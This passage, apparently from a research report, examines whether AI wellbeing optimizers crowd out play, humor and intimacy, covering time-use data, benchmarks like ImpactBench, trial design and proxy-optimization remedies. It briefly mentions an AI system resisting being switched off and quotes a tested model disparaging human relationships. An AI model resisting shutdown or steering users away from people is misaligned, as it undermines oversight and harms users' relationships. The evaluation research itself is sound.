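Listening to thousands of hours of recordings is expensive, but a wealthy company could pay for it or study only a small sample of its users. Intimacy is often expensive to measure too, since a good study may have to question both people in a relationship and follow them for months.

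Random measurement error makes an effect harder to detect, but a larger study can compensate. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, an experiment needs about 25 percent more participants than it would with a perfect one. A larger study doesn't correct systematic error. A system that classifies all teasing as hostile will misjudge friendly teasing no matter how many friendships it analyzes. This problem is worst for humor because a joke's meaning depends so much on who is joking with whom.

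Psychologists call it reactivity when measurement changes what people do or feel. Etkin's pedometers, for example, made walking less enjoyable, and a more accurate pedometer would have the same problem. Play is especially vulnerable because it depends on why people do it.

Setting a target can do more damage than measuring alone. In an experiment reported in 2015, the economist George Loewenstein and colleagues asked some married couples to double how often they had sex. The couples had more sex, which a system that counted only frequency would have recorded as a success, but they enjoyed it less and didn't become happier.

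Researchers can measure play, humor and intimacy, at least in part. An occasional confidential survey can detect a large change in closeness or laughter. It is much harder to produce an inexpensive daily measure that software could safely maximize.

### Children's play and time with friends

The longest records of play concern children. KPBS (2024), a public broadcaster in San Diego, reports that by some estimates unstructured play among young Americans fell by nearly 25 percent between 1981 and 1997. Facebook launched in 2004, so personalized feeds can't explain that decline.

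*A child's day* compares British time diaries from 1974–75, 2000–01 and 2014–15. Children spent less time in unstructured play outside the home, and more on screens and homework. More time in sport partly made up for the loss. Proposed causes include parents' fears about safety, new technology and pressure to do well at school. The diaries can undercount play, since a video game with friends counts as screen time. Mullan, who studies children's time use at Aston University, writes that Britain's high-quality national diaries from children themselves run only to 2015. They predate chat assistants and AI coaches.

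Adults' time with friends has also fallen. Pandey (2026), in *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing*, reports that it fell from 45 to 35 minutes a day over 20 years, and from an hour to 35 minutes among people aged 15 to 24. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives 41 minutes for 2015 and 35 for 2025, although a government shutdown left a six-week gap in the latest data.

The share of Americans who socialized on an average day fell from 38 to 30 percent over the same ten years. Dividing the minutes by these shares gives about 108 minutes per person who socialized in 2015 and 117 in 2025. Get-togethers became less common but not shorter, the opposite of what the sleep app's advice to leave dinner early would produce if it were widespread. Time spent on games and leisure computer use rose from 25 to 37 minutes a day. This category combines board games, video games and social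 media, so some of the increase may be play.

European surveys show a similar decline in time with friends. According to the OECD's *Trends in social connections*, the share of people in 21 European countries who met friends every day fell from 21 percent in 2006 to 16 percent in 2015 and 12 percent in 2022. Daily contact with friends by phone, text or internet rose from 24 to 28 percent. People aged 16 to 24 had the steepest recent fall in seeing friends daily and no significant rise in remote contact.

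A longer American series suggests that the change began well before social media. Rinderknecht, Negraia and colleagues (2026), in *Unmarried and Increasingly Alone*, used diaries from people aged 19 to 65 to measure leisure time spent alone:

| Year | 1965 | 1975 | 1998 | 2003 | 2010 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes a day | 58 | 75 | 87 | 100 | 112 | 119 |

The increase was about 1.1 minutes per year from 1965 to 2003 and about 1.3 from 2003 to 2018. Within the later period, it slowed from about 1.7 minutes per year between 2003 and 2010 to about 0.9 between 2010 and 2018. If personalized feeds were the main cause, we would expect the increase to have sped up more after 2003, and especially after 2010. Most of the added time went to watching television and video. Feeds could still have replaced older causes that were fading, and the diaries miss much of the socializing people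 do online.

After adjusting for differences such as age and education, Rinderknecht and colleagues found that unmarried people who lived alone gained 118 minutes of solitary leisure, while everyone else gained 40. Leisure in company fell by 41 minutes among those living alone but barely changed among the rest, so most people gained time alone with little loss of shared leisure.

Atalay (2024), in *A twenty-first century of solitude*, examined the roughly 11 hours a day for which the American survey records who people were with. The share of that time people spent alone rose from 43.5 percent in 2003 to 48.7 percent in 2019 and 49.7 percent in 2022. Time with people from other households fell by about 50 minutes a day, with roughly 30 minutes of that decline occurring by 2019, before the pandemic. Atalay found that smaller households, an older population and more digital socializing explain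 part of the rise in time alone, but a substantial increase remains.

Not every survey shows a decline. Atalay cites a 2015 analysis of another national survey, the General Social Survey, that found no trend in how often Americans spent an evening with friends, neighbors or relatives. Nightingale's *16% of Americans spend NO TIME with their friends* reports a Gallup poll that found that the share of people who see no friends in a typical week had doubled since 2004. In that poll, younger adults had kept up with their friends better than older ones, whereas the time diaries show the steepest decline among the young.

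### Shared meals

Shared meals are a useful sign of closeness, since people often talk while they eat. The *World Happiness Report 2025* calculated from time diaries that in 2023 about one in four people in the United States had eaten all their meals alone the previous day, 53 percent more than in 2003. The increase was greatest among young people.

The European record is more encouraging. The OECD tracked how many people in 22 countries met friends or family for a meal or drink at least once a month. Between 2009 and 2022, the share who could not afford this fell from 9 percent to 5 percent. The share who didn't meet for other reasons was 20 percent in 2021, during the pandemic, but returned to its earlier level of about 11 percent the next year. Because the threshold is monthly, these figures would not show a drop from weekly dinners to monthly ones.

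### Sexual frequency

Surveys of sex go back more than 30 years in several countries. The table combines three, each with its own measure, so it shows trends within a country but not differences between countries.

| Group and measure | Early 1990s | 2000s | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| British women aged 16–44, sex at least 10 times in the past month | 18.4% (1991) | 20.6% (2001) | 13.2% (2012) |
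| British men aged 16–44, same measure | 19.9% (1991) | 20.2% (2001) | 14.4% (2012) |
| French women aged 18–69, average times in the past four weeks | 8.1 (1992) | 8.6 (2006) | 6.0 (2023) |
| French men aged 18–69, same measure | 9.0 (1992) | 8.7 (2006) | 6.7 (2023) |
| Americans aged 18–64, sex at least weekly | 55% (1990) | — | 37% (2024) |

The British figures come from *Changes in, and factors associated with, frequency of sex in Britain* (Wellings, Palmer and colleagues, 2019). The decline in how often people had sex was steepest among people aged 25 and over and among couples who were married or living together. It came some time after 2001, and Wellings and colleagues note that the iPhone arrived in 2007 and a global recession in 2008. They suggest that people may feel less pressure to exaggerate how often they have sex, or that women may feel freer to refuse it. They find the stress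 and "busyness" of modern life the most compelling explanation because of the age of the people most affected.

In the British survey, the share of people who said they would prefer more sex also rose between 2001 and 2012, from 39 to 51 percent among women and from 51 to 64 percent among men. This is better evidence of a real loss than the fall in frequency, because it suggests that many people weren't simply choosing to have less sex.

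In *Historical Trends in Sexual Activity and Sexual Health in France (1992–2023)*, Bajos, Bozon and colleagues (2026) found that the share of women who had had sex without really wanting to, to please a partner, fell from 51 percent in 2006 to 43 percent in 2023. The share of women who were very satisfied with their sex lives stayed at about 45 percent, while men's satisfaction was lower than in 1992 but slightly higher than in 2006. Part of the decline in sexual frequency was probably a drop in sex that one partner hadn't wanted. The frequency figures cover only people with a regular partner who had had sex in the past year, and the question was worded slightly differently in 2006.

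*The Sex Recession*, a report by the Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage, found that the share of American adults under 30 who had had no sex in the past year doubled from 12 to 24 percent between 2010 and 2024. The institute blames smartphones and other digital media. In the same survey, however, weekly sex among all adults began to decline around 2000, before smartphones were common. Fewer young people also live with a partner, and the institute quotes a study that found that less dating and less drinking were the most important causes among young adults. *Trends in Frequency of Sexual Activity and Number of Sexual Partners* reports that the share of American men aged 18 to 44 having weekly sex fell from 60.4 percent in 2000–02 to 46.7 percent in 2016–18.

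Later British comparisons will be harder to trust. According to i-Base's *Latest NATSAL survey reports low engagement with sexual health clinics*, 25 percent of the people approached for the newest survey responded, down from 58 percent a decade earlier. People who agree to answer questions about sex may differ from those who don't.

### Laughter

No long-running national series seems to count jokes or laughs. The closest substitute is Gallup's yes-or-no question about whether people smiled or laughed a lot the previous day. Worldwide, 74 percent said yes in 2018 (World Economic Forum, 2019) and 72 percent in 2025 (Gallup, *Emotional Wellbeing*). Gallup's *State of the World's Emotional Health 2026* (2026) describes the figure as essentially unchanged since 2006, although the share of people who enjoyed much of the previous day has declined.

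This is evidence against a worldwide collapse in laughter. But someone who laughed 25 times a day in 2006 and 15 times in 2025 might answer yes in both years. The average could also hide a decline in countries where people use many AI products, if laughter increased elsewhere.

### Whether heavier users lost more

If optimized systems caused these declines, people who used them more should usually show larger declines. The long-running surveys rarely record how much people use these systems, so researchers have to rely on rough comparisons.

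Young people use social media heavily, and their time with friends fell sharply in both the American and European data, which fits the idea that feeds replaced some of that time. But the share of Europeans aged 65 and over who never met friends also rose, from 5.9 percent in 2015 to 11.4 percent in 2022. The pandemic may have had more to do with that rise. In Britain, sex declined more among people over 25 than among younger people. Wellings and colleagues also cite an American study in which sex declined most among people who didn't watch pornography. If pornography were replacing sex, we would expect the opposite.

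A rough comparison by income suggests that health trackers are unlikely to be the main cause of the rise in time spent alone. Pew Research Center reported in 2020 that 31 percent of Americans in households earning at least $75,000 used a smartwatch or fitness tracker, compared with 12 percent of those in households earning under $30,000. Yet Atalay found that time alone rose more in low-income households (7.0 percentage points) than in high-income ones (3.4). Trackers could still have affected the people who wore them.

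Gallup's 2026 report has the broadest data on social media, from 97 countries. People who used social media for between 30 minutes and two hours a day tended to report higher wellbeing than those who used it more or less. Gallup warns that the link is modest and that causation could run in either direction. Gallup didn't ask which platforms people used, so the data can't be used to compare feeds ranked for satisfaction with feeds ranked for clicks.

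### Why a national trend cannot show crowding out

We can't tell from a national trend what would have happened if AI systems hadn't optimized wellbeing metrics. Part of a trend can also come from changes in the makeup of the population. Between 1965 and 2018, unmarried people living alone rose from 7 to 21 percent of the people in Rinderknecht and colleagues' data. In 1965, this group already had about an hour more solitary leisure a day than other people. Its growth would have added eight or nine minutes to the national average for daily solitary leisure even if nobody in either group had changed their habits.

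A flat trend is also inconclusive. Gallup's laughter figure could have stayed level because AI had no effect, or because AI reduced laughter while something else, such as rising incomes, increased it.

National averages can also miss a serious effect on a small group. If 5 percent of Americans used an AI coach that cut their socializing by ten minutes a day, the national average would fall by half a minute. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports socializing in whole minutes, so rounding could hide the loss.

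## Designing an evaluation that would detect a loss

National trends can't isolate the effect of one AI system, so detecting crowding out requires a purpose-built test. Most existing AI tests concerned with users' wellbeing score what a model writes in made-up conversations. These tests are quick and cheap to run, but they don't measure how the model's users spend their evenings, or how much they joke and see friends.

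### How ImpactBench works

One of the broadest tests is ImpactBench, which researchers at the MIT Media Lab and several universities released in October 2026. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) takes 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks, some existing and some submitted by experts. Each metric covers one behavior that a judge can observe in a conversation, such as encouraging the user to see friends. A model passes 460 of the metrics by showing a good behavior and the other 349 by avoiding a bad one.

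For each metric, a language model writes three situations, each in one version for a teenager and one for an adult. A second language model plays the user, with a personality, a reason for seeking help and a hidden goal of making the tested model fail. In one example, a learner can't choose between a design course and a programming course and presses the tested model to decide. At the third turn, the learner brings up an enrollment deadline.

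Each conversation lasts at most six turns. A third language model then uses the transcript and a definition of the behavior to judge whether the behavior occurred, without being told whether the behavior counts as good or bad. Testing ten models with six conversations for each of the 809 metrics requires 48,540 conversations.

The ten models showed the good behaviors in 68.7 percent of the relevant conversations and avoided the bad ones in 53.1 percent. An earlier preview from the MIT Media Lab, with 375 metrics and 14 models, found instead that every model was better at avoiding harm than at doing good. The metrics, the models and the judge had all changed in between, so even the headline result seems to depend a lot on the test's design.

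Nineteen outside experts checked a sample of the conversations, covering 18 metrics. Where several experts had rated the same conversations, the AI judge matched the majority's verdict 83.3 percent of the time. But the experts thought the conversations tested the metric adequately in only 20 of 33 assessments.

### Play, humor and intimacy in ImpactBench

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues sort their metrics into 14 subareas, from physical health to law. None of the subareas or the 26 benchmarks is named for play or humor, though individual metrics could touch on them.

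Creativity comes closest, and the models did well on it, passing 80.5 percent of the positive metrics. These metrics cover things like suggesting alternatives and refining an idea without losing what the user meant. An assistant could do all of that for someone who hates writing a funny wedding speech. One of the 26 benchmarks, the Creativity Support Index, has the same name as an older questionnaire that asks people how much they enjoyed using a creative tool, but a judge who has only a transcript would have to guess how much the user enjoyed it.

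In existing evaluations, intimacy appears mostly as a hazard. A benchmark called Emotional Dependence has three positive metrics and twelve negative ones. A model fails a negative metric if, for example, it expresses love, uses pet names or brings up shared memories. The models passed only 35 percent of the time. They avoided pet names and terms of endearment in 13.3 percent of the conversations that tested for them. The simulated users were trying to provoke failures, so real users probably encounter such language much less often.

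There are good reasons to worry about a chatbot that declares its love, particularly to a teenager. But a rule against pet names could also apply to a model that joins in a pirate game and calls the user "me hearty". Some of the expert reviewers questioned whether feeling close to an AI should always count as harmful.

MIT Media Lab's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans* summarizes its results for the public in a one-page "AI Nutrition Label". On the sample labels, models get grades for avoiding "sexual & intimate behavior" and for promoting social interaction, creativity and wellbeing. These goals are compatible if the intimate behavior is the model's own. But someone who reads only the grade can't tell whether a model declined to flirt with a fourteen-year-old or declined to help a married couple talk about sex.

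Anyone can propose a missing metric through MIT Media Lab's *Open Submission*, which lists intimacy and happiness among the relevant topics. Contributors must supply evidence that the behavior matters, messages that might elicit it, and a yes-or-no question for the judge. A contributor could easily propose a metric for play. The message might be a request for help inventing a national anthem for a cat, and the question might be whether the model joined in. But this would measure the model's playfulness, not the user's own play.

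### Other flourishing benchmarks

One of ImpactBench's 26 sources is the Flourishing AI Benchmark, described in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,229 questions, each asked without a follow-up, on seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. More than three-quarters have a fixed correct answer. The relationship questions come partly from a practice exam for family therapists, so a model can score well on them by giving answers a therapist should know.

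The overall score is a geometric mean, the seventh root of the seven scores multiplied together. Imbalance lowers the score, and a model with a zero for relationships would get zero overall, however good its financial advice. Hilliard and colleagues chose this method so that strength in one dimension couldn't hide weakness in another, which makes it better than adding the scores up. But it protects only the dimensions it includes. Play is left out, like the features missing from the proxy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, so a model could be useless at play without directly losing any points.

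The companionship benchmark INTIMA has an *AI-Companionship Leaderboard* that reports how often a model's replies reinforce companionship, with lower scores counting as better. One of its categories is "Relationship & Intimacy". Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2026), who created the benchmark, note in their conference slides that one newer OpenAI model kept firmer boundaries than its predecessor and that users complained it was "colder". A developer who watched only the leaderboard would have recorded an improvement and missed the complaints.

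Humor gets some attention elsewhere. For example, researchers have scored how well a model's jokes suit a particular user, but the user was another language model.

A different approach starts from Nussbaum's capabilities, which include play. *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification* (Jenkins and Nericcio, 2023) proposes a "Human Impact Scorecard" for AI systems based on her work and that of the economist Amartya Sen. Evaluators would first pick the capabilities that fit the goal of the field where the system operates, then choose metrics for them. This keeps the scorecard manageable, but it could exclude play at the first step. Evaluators of a sleep app, for example, would pick capabilities related to sleep and probably wouldn't track whether users gave up late dinners.

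### What a transcript leaves out

Even a benchmark with excellent metrics for play, humor and intimacy would measure only the model's side of a conversation. An assistant that ends every chat by telling the user to call a friend would presumably pass a metric for encouraging social connection. The user might then call the friend, or might feel that talking to the assistant was enough company for one evening, but the transcript would be the same in both cases.

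Some effects found in earlier trials could not have shown up in a transcript. A judge reading transcripts from the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues could have noticed that one AI was agreeable, but not that its users became less satisfied with their friends and family.

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that comfort and relief show up immediately in users' ratings, while any weakening of users' relationships builds up over many conversations. A six-turn test with a simulated user can't capture that weakening, because it is too short and the simulated user has no relationships.

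The people who build these benchmarks mostly agree. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues call their metrics "behavioral proxies" and say that passing them doesn't show users are better off. Hilliard and colleagues say that finding out whether people flourish on a model's advice would take a study that follows them over time.

Benchmarks are still worth running because a developer can test a model before release and drop a version that belittles users' friends. In one ImpactBench conversation, a user complained about their sister's unhelpful advice, and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash eventually described itself as a "more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation". A developer can treat that reply as a warning sign without waiting for a year-long trial. But researchers have to study users to find out whether they joke, play or confide less.

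### A field evaluation, step by step

A company whose AI coach raises a wellbeing score made up of sleep, exercise and a weekly satisfaction rating might want to know whether the coach also reduces play, humor or intimacy in its users' lives.

The evaluation should begin by choosing some outcomes that nobody may use to train or adjust the AI system. These could include time spent with friends, how often people laughed with someone, whether they felt understood by a person close to them, and whether they did anything just for fun. Engineers should also not use these outcomes to decide which changes to launch, because launching only the changes that raise an outcome measure is another way of optimizing it.

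Keeping an evaluation separate from training is hard, because a good measure is tempting to train on. Anderson and colleagues suggest that companies contact willing users days or weeks after a conversation, first to evaluate the system and later, if the answers prove valid, to train it. Training on these answers might well produce a better AI coach. But once the coach learns to raise the answer to "Did you feel close to someone this week?", a higher answer is weaker evidence of closeness. The company would need to reserve other questions for evaluation and never train on them.

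Next, the researchers should publish their predictions before they collect any data, naming the main outcomes, the smallest loss they would care about and the users they expect to lose most. If they test twelve unrelated outcomes at the usual 5 percent threshold and the coach has no effect, they have a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm. A company that wanted good news could also pick its favorite result. Based on the twenty-hour example, the researchers could predict that play will fall first among people who already exercise a lot.

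The evaluation should then randomly assign users to two groups. One gets the coach that raises the wellbeing score, and a holdout group gets the same app with a coach that answers questions without trying to raise any score. Both groups should see the same step counts and sleep data. Otherwise the trial would mix the effect of the coach with the effect of tracking, which Etkin found could reduce enjoyment without any coach. Everyone should agree to take part, but they needn't know which coach they have. This is an advantage over experiments in which people knowingly give up an app and may make a special effort to see friends.

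In a workplace, it makes more sense to assign whole teams than individual workers. If software staggers the breaks of half a team, the other half also has fewer people to have coffee with.

The holdout should last about a year, because people's social lives change with the seasons and early reactions can mislead. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warm assistant lost most of its advantage over a cold one within a month. The company will probably update its language model several times in a year, so it should give every update to both groups so that only the coach's objective differs.

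Because a year is a long time to wait for an answer, the researchers could set dates in advance, say at three and six months, to review the results and stop the trial if the losses are large. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that worked for years on the harms of social media, says strong evidence of those harms arrived only after a generation had grown up with the products.

During the year, the evaluators would also sample daily life with the diaries and phone prompts that psychologists already use. Because prompts can change what people do, only a randomly chosen part of each group should get them, and the rest should answer a short survey at the end. For intimacy, it would help to question a friend or partner too, with everyone's consent, because a user may feel that a relationship is going well while the other person feels ignored.

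At the end of the evaluation, the company could switch the score off for some users and watch what they do. Someone who had been going to dinner mainly to meet a "social connection" target may stop. The puzzle experiments on rewards used the same approach.

The researchers would then compare the gain in the wellbeing score with any change in play, humor and intimacy. Suppose sleep improved by 0.20 SD and time with friends fell by 0.05 SD. The researchers couldn't tell from these numbers alone whether the trade was a good one, because an SD of sleep may matter more or less to someone than an SD of time with friends. They could ask users whether they would accept the trade. They should also ask the holdout group, because people who have spent a year with the score may have come to care more about it.

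### Varying how hard the coach pushes

Comparing one coach with no coach can mislead even in a large trial. In the twenty-hour example, a week with sixteen hours of exercise and four of play is worth exactly as much as the starting week, which had four hours of exercise and sixteen of play. A trial that compared only these two weeks would show no effect from the coach. It would not show that the splits in between are worth more, or that the week's value falls steeply if the coach replaces all the play with exercise.

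The company should therefore test several strengths, for instance by varying how often the coach gives advice or how many points users earn for following it. It shouldn't push anyone harder than it would consider pushing users in the real product. The pattern of results across strengths helps distinguish explanations that look alike in a simple comparison.

| As the coach pushes harder | Likely explanation |
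|---|---|
| The score rises and play falls steadily | Play competes with the score |
| The score rises, and play holds steady at first but then falls | Play competes, but weak optimization left it alone |
| The score rises and play stays the same | Play doesn't compete with the score |
| The score and play both rise | Play helps the score, or a better score makes play easier |
| The score doesn't change | The coach isn't optimizing effectively, so the trial can't test crowding out |

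The last row is easy to forget. A company might announce that its coach had no effect on users' friendships when it had no effect on anything else either.

### How many people the trial needs

The number of people depends mostly on the smallest loss the researchers want to detect. Researchers usually want 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size if it is real. They also usually accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, counting errors in both directions. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

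n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.68 / d²

where d is the effect in SD. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. Because d is squared, an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

Detecting the loss of one evening out a month, an effect of 0.5 SD in the earlier example, takes 63 people per group. Detecting a loss of about one evening a year, an effect of 0.05 SD, takes about 6,270 per group. The combined drop in reported experience in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge was 0.038 SD, which would take about 10,860 per group to detect. The Bloom trial had 54 people in all, and a simple comparison of groups that small can reliably detect only effects of about 0.76 SD or larger.

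A loss of one evening a year per user adds up to 100 million evenings for an app with 100 million users. That total may justify a trial of more than 12,000 people, though the loss to a single user probably wouldn't.

Asking the same people several times reduces the number, because a person's good and bad weeks partly cancel out. If the researchers average k answers from each person, and any two of the answers have a correlation of r, they can multiply n by

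(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If evaluators ask each participant the same question four times during the trial, and the correlation r between answers is 0.5, they need 0.625 times as many participants as they would with one answer each. If they also ask everyone once before the trial and adjust for that answer, the multiplier falls by r², or 0.25, to 0.375. The saving is smaller if the loss appears only late in the year, because the early answers dilute it.

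Assigning whole teams raises the number, because teammates resemble each other and so each extra teammate adds less information. For teams of m people, the researchers have to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)c

where c is the share of the variation in the outcome that comes from differences between teams. The table shows what this does for an effect of 0.05 SD, assuming r is 0.5 and c is 0.05.

| Design | People per group |
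|---|---|
| One answer from each person | 6,270 |
| Average of four answers | 3,920 |
| Average of four answers, adjusted for one before the trial | 2,350 |
| One answer each, assigned in teams of 12 | 9,720 |
| One answer each, assigned in offices of 200 | 68,680 |

Small teams are clearly better than whole offices, if people in different teams don't mix much. Dropout and inattention also increase the number of participants needed. If a fifth of the participants drop out, the company has to recruit 7,840 per group to end up with 6,270. If only half of the users pay any attention to the coach, a loss of 0.05 SD among those who do becomes 0.025 SD on average, and the number needed rises to about 25,090 per group. A large company could find that many people quickly, although persuading them to answer surveys for a year would be harder. A university lab would struggle, so independent researchers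 may need companies to cooperate.

### False alarms and missed losses

A large sample protects against chance, but not against measuring the wrong thing or comparing the wrong people.

Novelty can cause errors in both directions. Users excited about their sleep scores may cancel a few dinners in the first month, then go back to their old habits, so a short trial would show a loss that didn't last. Or they may enjoy the new app at first, then lose interest in both it and the card games it replaced, so a short trial would miss the loss. Repeating the measurements throughout the year helps with both errors.

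People may also move an activity instead of giving it up, as when friends switch from Thursday dinner to Saturday lunch. If two coworkers move their jokes from the company's chat software to a private group, the company's records will show only that the joking stopped. Diaries that cover the whole week can catch these moves, while data from a single app usually can't.

Effects on friendships are more difficult to measure, because a canceled dinner affects at least two people. Suppose half of an app's users get the coach, and it leads each of them to cancel one dinner a month with a randomly chosen friend who also uses the app. A user with the coach loses that dinner and, on average, another half because friends cancel on them. A user in the holdout group loses only the half. The trial would therefore show a difference of one dinner a month, but if everyone had the coach, each user would lose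 two.

The opposite error can also occur if the coach prompts its users to invite people out and they invite each other instead of their friends in the holdout group. The coach will then seem to increase socializing when it has only shifted it from the holdout group to its users. One solution is to assign whole towns or circles of friends to the same group. Another is to give the coach to a tenth of users in some towns and nine-tenths in others, then check whether people without it do worse where more of their neighbors have it. Both designs need many more people, and neither would detect slow changes in what everyone considers normal, such as leaving every party at ten.

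A loss that falls on a few people can also be hard to detect in an average. If 5 percent of users lose 0.5 SD of closeness and the rest lose nothing, the average loss is 0.025 SD, which takes about 25,090 people per group to detect. But if the researchers can identify the vulnerable users in advance, they need only 63 of them per group, and a random sample of about 1,250 users per group should include that many. This is the best reason to register predictions about who will lose closeness. Denton and colleagues describe evidence that AI companions can benefit people who already have a moderate social network, but they also describe a risk of dependence. Gains for some users could therefore plausibly cancel out losses for others.

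If the researchers guess wrong about who is vulnerable, they can still look beyond the average, for example by comparing how many people in each group saw no friends in the past month. They should treat any pattern they find only afterward as a prediction to test in the next trial, since anyone who searches enough subgroups will find one that seems to be suffering.

Dropouts can also bias the results, particularly when one group loses more people than the other, as happened in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues. If users who miss their friends are the first to delete a coaching app, the people who remain will look contented. Researchers should keep surveying people after they stop using the app.

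### What would count against crowding out

A result that is "not statistically significant" doesn't show that there was no loss. With 500 people per group, the margin of error is about ±0.12 SD, so even an estimate of exactly zero would be compatible with a loss of 0.1 SD. With 6,270 per group, the margin is about ±0.035 SD. That sample size gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a loss of 0.05 SD and, if the coach has no effect, an 80 percent chance of ruling out a loss that large.

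The most convincing evidence against the hypothesis would be a trial in which the wellbeing score rose substantially, and rose more when the coach pushed harder. The margins of error would also have to exclude any loss of play, humor or intimacy that the researchers had said they would care about. Both results would have to hold after a year, at the strongest setting and among the users the researchers expected to lose most. People's reasons for seeing their friends should also look the same in both groups after the company switches the score off.

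A clear increase in play, humor or intimacy would be even stronger evidence, at least for that good. Better sleep might make people funnier, or a coach might persuade someone to join a football team. If the increase grew with the strength of the coach, it would be hard to attribute to chance.

The hypothesis would gain support if play fell as the score rose, fell further with a stronger coach, and recovered after the coach stopped pushing.

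The results could easily differ for play, humor and intimacy. If people played less but joked as much as before, the hypothesis would hold for play but not for humor, and these findings would apply only to the coach tested. A feed or a workplace scheduling system affects different hours of people's day and would need its own trial.

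## Ways to protect what the metric misses

If a trial shows that an AI coach reduces the time users spend with their friends, the company can redefine the wellbeing score or limit how much of people's lives the score influences.

### Adding the missing good to the score

The most obvious remedy is to reward play, humor or intimacy directly. The company then needs a way to measure whichever it rewards and a suitable weight for it. Instagram asks whether a reel is funny, which suggests that this is feasible for some kinds of humor. But in the twenty-hour example, too small a weight leaves little play, and a score that simply adds up hours can leave none.

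People may also start to pursue what is measured for the sake of the score. Suppose the sleep app gives points to users who say they laughed with someone that day. Users can earn the points with a real laugh, a polite laugh or just by saying yes. The coach can raise the score by asking right after dinner, when users are most likely to say yes.

The damage depends on whether the app rewards play, humor or affection. Play suffers most because it depends on the player's reasons for playing, while a joke told for points can still be funny. Affection is more fragile than humor, since much of the value of a loving message lies in what it reveals about the sender. If someone sends their partner four spontaneous messages a week and six more to earn points, a partner who knows about the points can't tell which are which, so the sincere messages lose some of their meaning too. A plain reminder probably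 does less harm, as people have long put birthdays in their calendars without causing offense.

### Changing the target over time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider leaving the missing goods unscored but forbidding the system to change them. In their model, if every omitted feature stays constant, a suitable proxy can rise only when the person's life improves. For the person who exercises for four hours, plays for four and wastes twelve, fully optimizing exercise raised the value of the week from 4.00 to only 4.47. If the watch must leave the four hours of play unchanged, exercise can rise to sixteen hours and the week is worth 6.00.

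If someone already spends all twenty hours on exercise and play, the same rule would block any change, even if they exercise too little. The rule also requires the system to avoid side effects on things its designers may never have listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult.

Their other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. They define the sensitivity of a feature as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

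where U is true utility, C is the use of resources and sᵢ is the amount of the feature. Sensitivity is roughly how much a person gains from spending a little more of their resources on that feature. In the twenty-hour example, where the only resource is time, it changes as hours move from play to exercise:

| Exercise (hours) | Play (hours) | Sensitivity of exercise | Sensitivity of play |
|---|---|---|---|
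| 4 | 16 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.144 | 0.177 |

The watch should therefore reward exercise until the person reaches ten hours, and switch to rewarding play if they go past that. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that tracking the most sensitive features improves the person's life as long as the system makes small enough changes between updates and never gives up one thing without getting as much as it can of another. Without the second condition, a system could destroy a lot of play for a tiny gain in exercise, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. They also prove that a system will eventually reach the best possible state if it trades only between the most and least sensitive features and holds the rest constant.

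Neth objects that finding these sensitivities means measuring every feature and the true value of a person's life. Someone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. The objection is serious for the full scheme, but a designer whose proxy tracks one feature at a time needs to know only which feature is most sensitive. An app could ask its users every month whether they would most like another hour of sleep, exercise or time with friends. The answers would be rough, and users couldn't choose anything the app left off the list.

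A company can also use several proxies and accept only changes that do well on all of them. Neth notes that machine-learning researchers already use this technique, but that the whole set can still omit something important. The proxies help only if they miss different things. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, neither mood nor general wellbeing reflected the change in people's social contact, so requiring both to hold steady would have added little protection.

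### Stopping when life seems to be getting worse

Neth himself suggests "chill optimization", which means pursuing the best available proxy until things seem to be getting worse, then stopping to look for a better one. This only requires noticing a decline, so the user of the sleep app doesn't need to know how much a dinner is worth to see that the last few months have been worse than the ones before.

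People may notice too late that their life is getting worse. Suppose the person in the twenty-hour example starts with four hours of exercise and moves another hour from play to exercise each week. Their life begins to get worse in the seventh week, when they reach eleven hours. If they notice four weeks later, they are exercising for fifteen hours and their week is worth 6.11, still slightly better than the 6.00 they started with. If they notice six weeks later, it is worth 5.86. If they had moved only half an hour a week, it would still be worth 6.22 after the same six-week delay, so noticing late does less harm when changes are slow.

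A decline may also have another cause, such as a new baby or a bad winter, and people may wrongly blame an app that helps. A holdout group can show whether the app is responsible for users on average, but not for one person. Neth adds that institutions may have reasons to keep optimizing after a proxy has failed, and that an AI system might resist being switched off. For a wellbeing app, value capture is probably a bigger obstacle to stopping than the system's resistance, because someone who has come to care mainly about the score may feel that life is improving.

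### Minimums and weaker optimization

A minimum protects a good without rewarding it. The table shows what happens in Neth's example if a system that maximizes happiness must keep some beauty:

| Minimum beauty | Happiness | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 6.00 |

Most of these minimums produce totals close to the best possible 6.64, so someone can be fairly wrong about where to set the minimum and still do a lot of good. A very high minimum reduces happiness too much.

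Setting a minimum for a good such as humor requires a rough measure of how much of it there is, but not of how much it is worth. A minimum also gives people less reason to fake the good, because jokes above the minimum earn nothing. Minimums work best for time. A coach could always leave two evenings a week unscheduled, which protects the chance to see friends but doesn't ensure that anyone enjoys it.

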